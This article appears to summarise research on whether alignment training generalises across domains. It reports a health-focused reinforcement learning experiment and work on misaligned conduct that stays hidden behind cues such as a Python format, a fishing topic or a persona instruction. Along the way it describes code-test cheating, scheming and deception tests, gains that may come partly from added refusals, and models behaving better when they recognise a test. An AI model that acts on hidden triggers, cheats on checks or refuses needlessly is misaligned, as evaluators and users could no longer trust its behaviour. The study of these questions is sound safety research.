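The experiment compared two models trained by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard training data. For the other, the new conversations replaced 5% of that data. In a further run, the replacement conversations were all about health.

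| Subject of the replaced 5% | Independent tests | Improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The health training even reduced cheating on impossible coding problems, raising the model's score from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). In the opposite experiment, a model trained on new conversations that excluded health and science did better on health tests.

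These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of alignment training generally stay within the domain where it was done. The health training was narrow in subject, but it rewarded conduct that is useful almost anywhere, such as admitting uncertainty. Typical refusal training is narrower because it teaches one response to one kind of request. Good conduct may therefore transfer better when training rewards a general trait than when it rewards a particular response.

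### What the controls rule out

The rewards contributed to the improvement, not just the variety and realism of the new conversations. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

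More frequent refusals explain some of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. On prompts that neither model refused, scores still improved on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points.

However, seven of those 20 tests measure the same traits that the training rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain is about 6 points when refusals are excluded. The gain is close to zero on two of these, a test of scheming (+0.2) and a test of deception in written reasoning (−0.3). Refusals may therefore account for much of the improvement on those two, although excluding refusals also changes which prompts are compared.

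A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. This is less likely in the 16 of the 53 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. Scores improved on 14 of those 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 must then be about 11.5 points. Some of the gain may depend on features of artificial tests, or the tests based on real use may have had less room for improvement.

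Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. The training rewarded the model for stating its uncertainty and correcting its own mistakes, and many graders may like answers that do this even if the model's underlying conduct is unchanged. The tests came from many different researchers and used different grading methods, including criteria written by physicians, so a quirk of one grader can't explain the whole pattern, though a preference that most graders share could explain part of it. Style is a less likely explanation for the reduction in cheating on code, because a more careful tone wouldn't by itself stop a model from cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues could test for style by having another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same voice before grading.

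The model trained on all 12 domains was also more skilled than the standard model. It scored 76.2% on a graduate-level science exam, compared with 71.5%, and 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4%. But some of the alignment gains could reflect more careful work in general, since a model that makes fewer factual errors will also do better on many tests of honesty.

The researchers report no tests in other languages, so the study leaves open whether the effects of this kind of training extend to Yoruba as well as they do to code. They could give the health-trained model the same alignment tests, along with ordinary exams, in several low-resource languages. If the gains in conduct held up as well as the exam scores did, that would be strong evidence against the general claim that capabilities transfer more readily than alignment training.

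### Why good and bad conduct may spread differently

Evans expects the effects of narrow training in good conduct to spread much as those of narrow training in bad conduct do, but thinks the practical stakes differ. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whether the model admires Nazis or cares only about making paperclips, but developers want a particular kind of good conduct nearly all the time. If a model with a billion users had a 1-in-1,000 chance of behaving in a seriously misaligned way with each one, it would behave that way with about a million people.

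This supports a modest version of Bushnaq's broad-target argument. Training may easily push a model toward good character in general and still miss the details developers care about, such as when to refuse a request and when to help. Jagadeesh and colleagues' average gain of 9.1 points is large for such a small change in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model became reliable in any domain.

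### Misconduct that remains behind a cue

A model can look aligned on average because its misconduct has become tied to a particular context. In the corrective-training experiment that Dubiński and colleagues ran in Evans's group, little misconduct remained, and it occurred mostly when the models had to format their answers like Python code.

Corrective training afterward removed far more misconduct than mixing good and bad examples in the same training run, even in the context where the models had learned the bad conduct. After mixed training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts less than 0.4% of the time, even when as much as 90% of its examples were insecure code. With the Python instruction, the rate was 25.0%, and reducing the share of insecure code to 20% lowered it only to 22.3%.

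The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

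Under the persona calculation, this may be because a generally malicious character wouldn't write the good examples, so mixing them in favors a character who is malicious only in certain contexts. The same could happen with safety training. If a model sees refusals only in English but helpful answers in many languages, all of its training fits a character who is cautious in English and always compliant in other languages. No one has shown that this causes the safety gap between languages, but it would fit the invented-format experiment, in which a model that had seen only helpful answers in the new format mostly stopped refusing in that format.

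Developers may not be able to guess which cues trigger the behavior. The researchers repeated the Hitler training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction, but rarely or never did without it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character, an instruction with similar wording but the opposite meaning.

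Including written reasoning in the training examples seems to weaken such cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 18.4% of the answers were misaligned. Adding reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. But examples from the same source with the reasoning removed still reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

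### How strongly scores move together

If one character governs a model's conduct, models that do well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models. The research group Epoch AI publishes correlations between capability benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

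| | Alignment evaluations | Capability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rank correlation between two tests | 0.107 (mean) | 0.73 (median) |
| Variation in the first component | 28.2% | about half |
| Models | 13 from OpenAI, from o3 to GPT-5.5 | Many developers, with some tests covering 2019 to 2025 |

The alignment correlation is weak but above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 that chance would usually produce. The first component accounts for 28.2% of the variation, but chance alone would give 15.3–20.8%. Capability scores are much more strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

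The range of models tested strongly affects these correlations. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any capability benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. OpenAI's 13 models are much closer in age and come from one developer, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears that skill is one broad property and alignment is a collection of separate habits.

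A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every score is the sum of a general factor and independent noise with a variance of 1. If the general factor has variance V across the models tested, the correlation between any two tests is

V / (V + 1)

A correlation of 0.73 requires V to be 2.7, and a correlation of 0.107 requires it to be 0.12, so the standard deviation of the general factor would be about 4.7 times as large in the first case. The whole gap could therefore arise from testing models whose general quality varied that much less, even if alignment were as unified as skill. Noisier grading would also lower the correlations among alignment tests.

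High correlations between capability scores wouldn't prove transfer. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations that would produce similar tables of scores. A single underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or the abilities may be separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. A second, smaller component in the data distinguishes Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for separate abilities.

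The health experiment is therefore better evidence about transfer than any of these correlations, because the researchers changed the training and measured the results. A fairer comparison of correlations would test the same models on both capability and alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues used three capability benchmarks to adjust the alignment scores of their 13 models, so they could report how strongly scores on those benchmarks correlate with one another.
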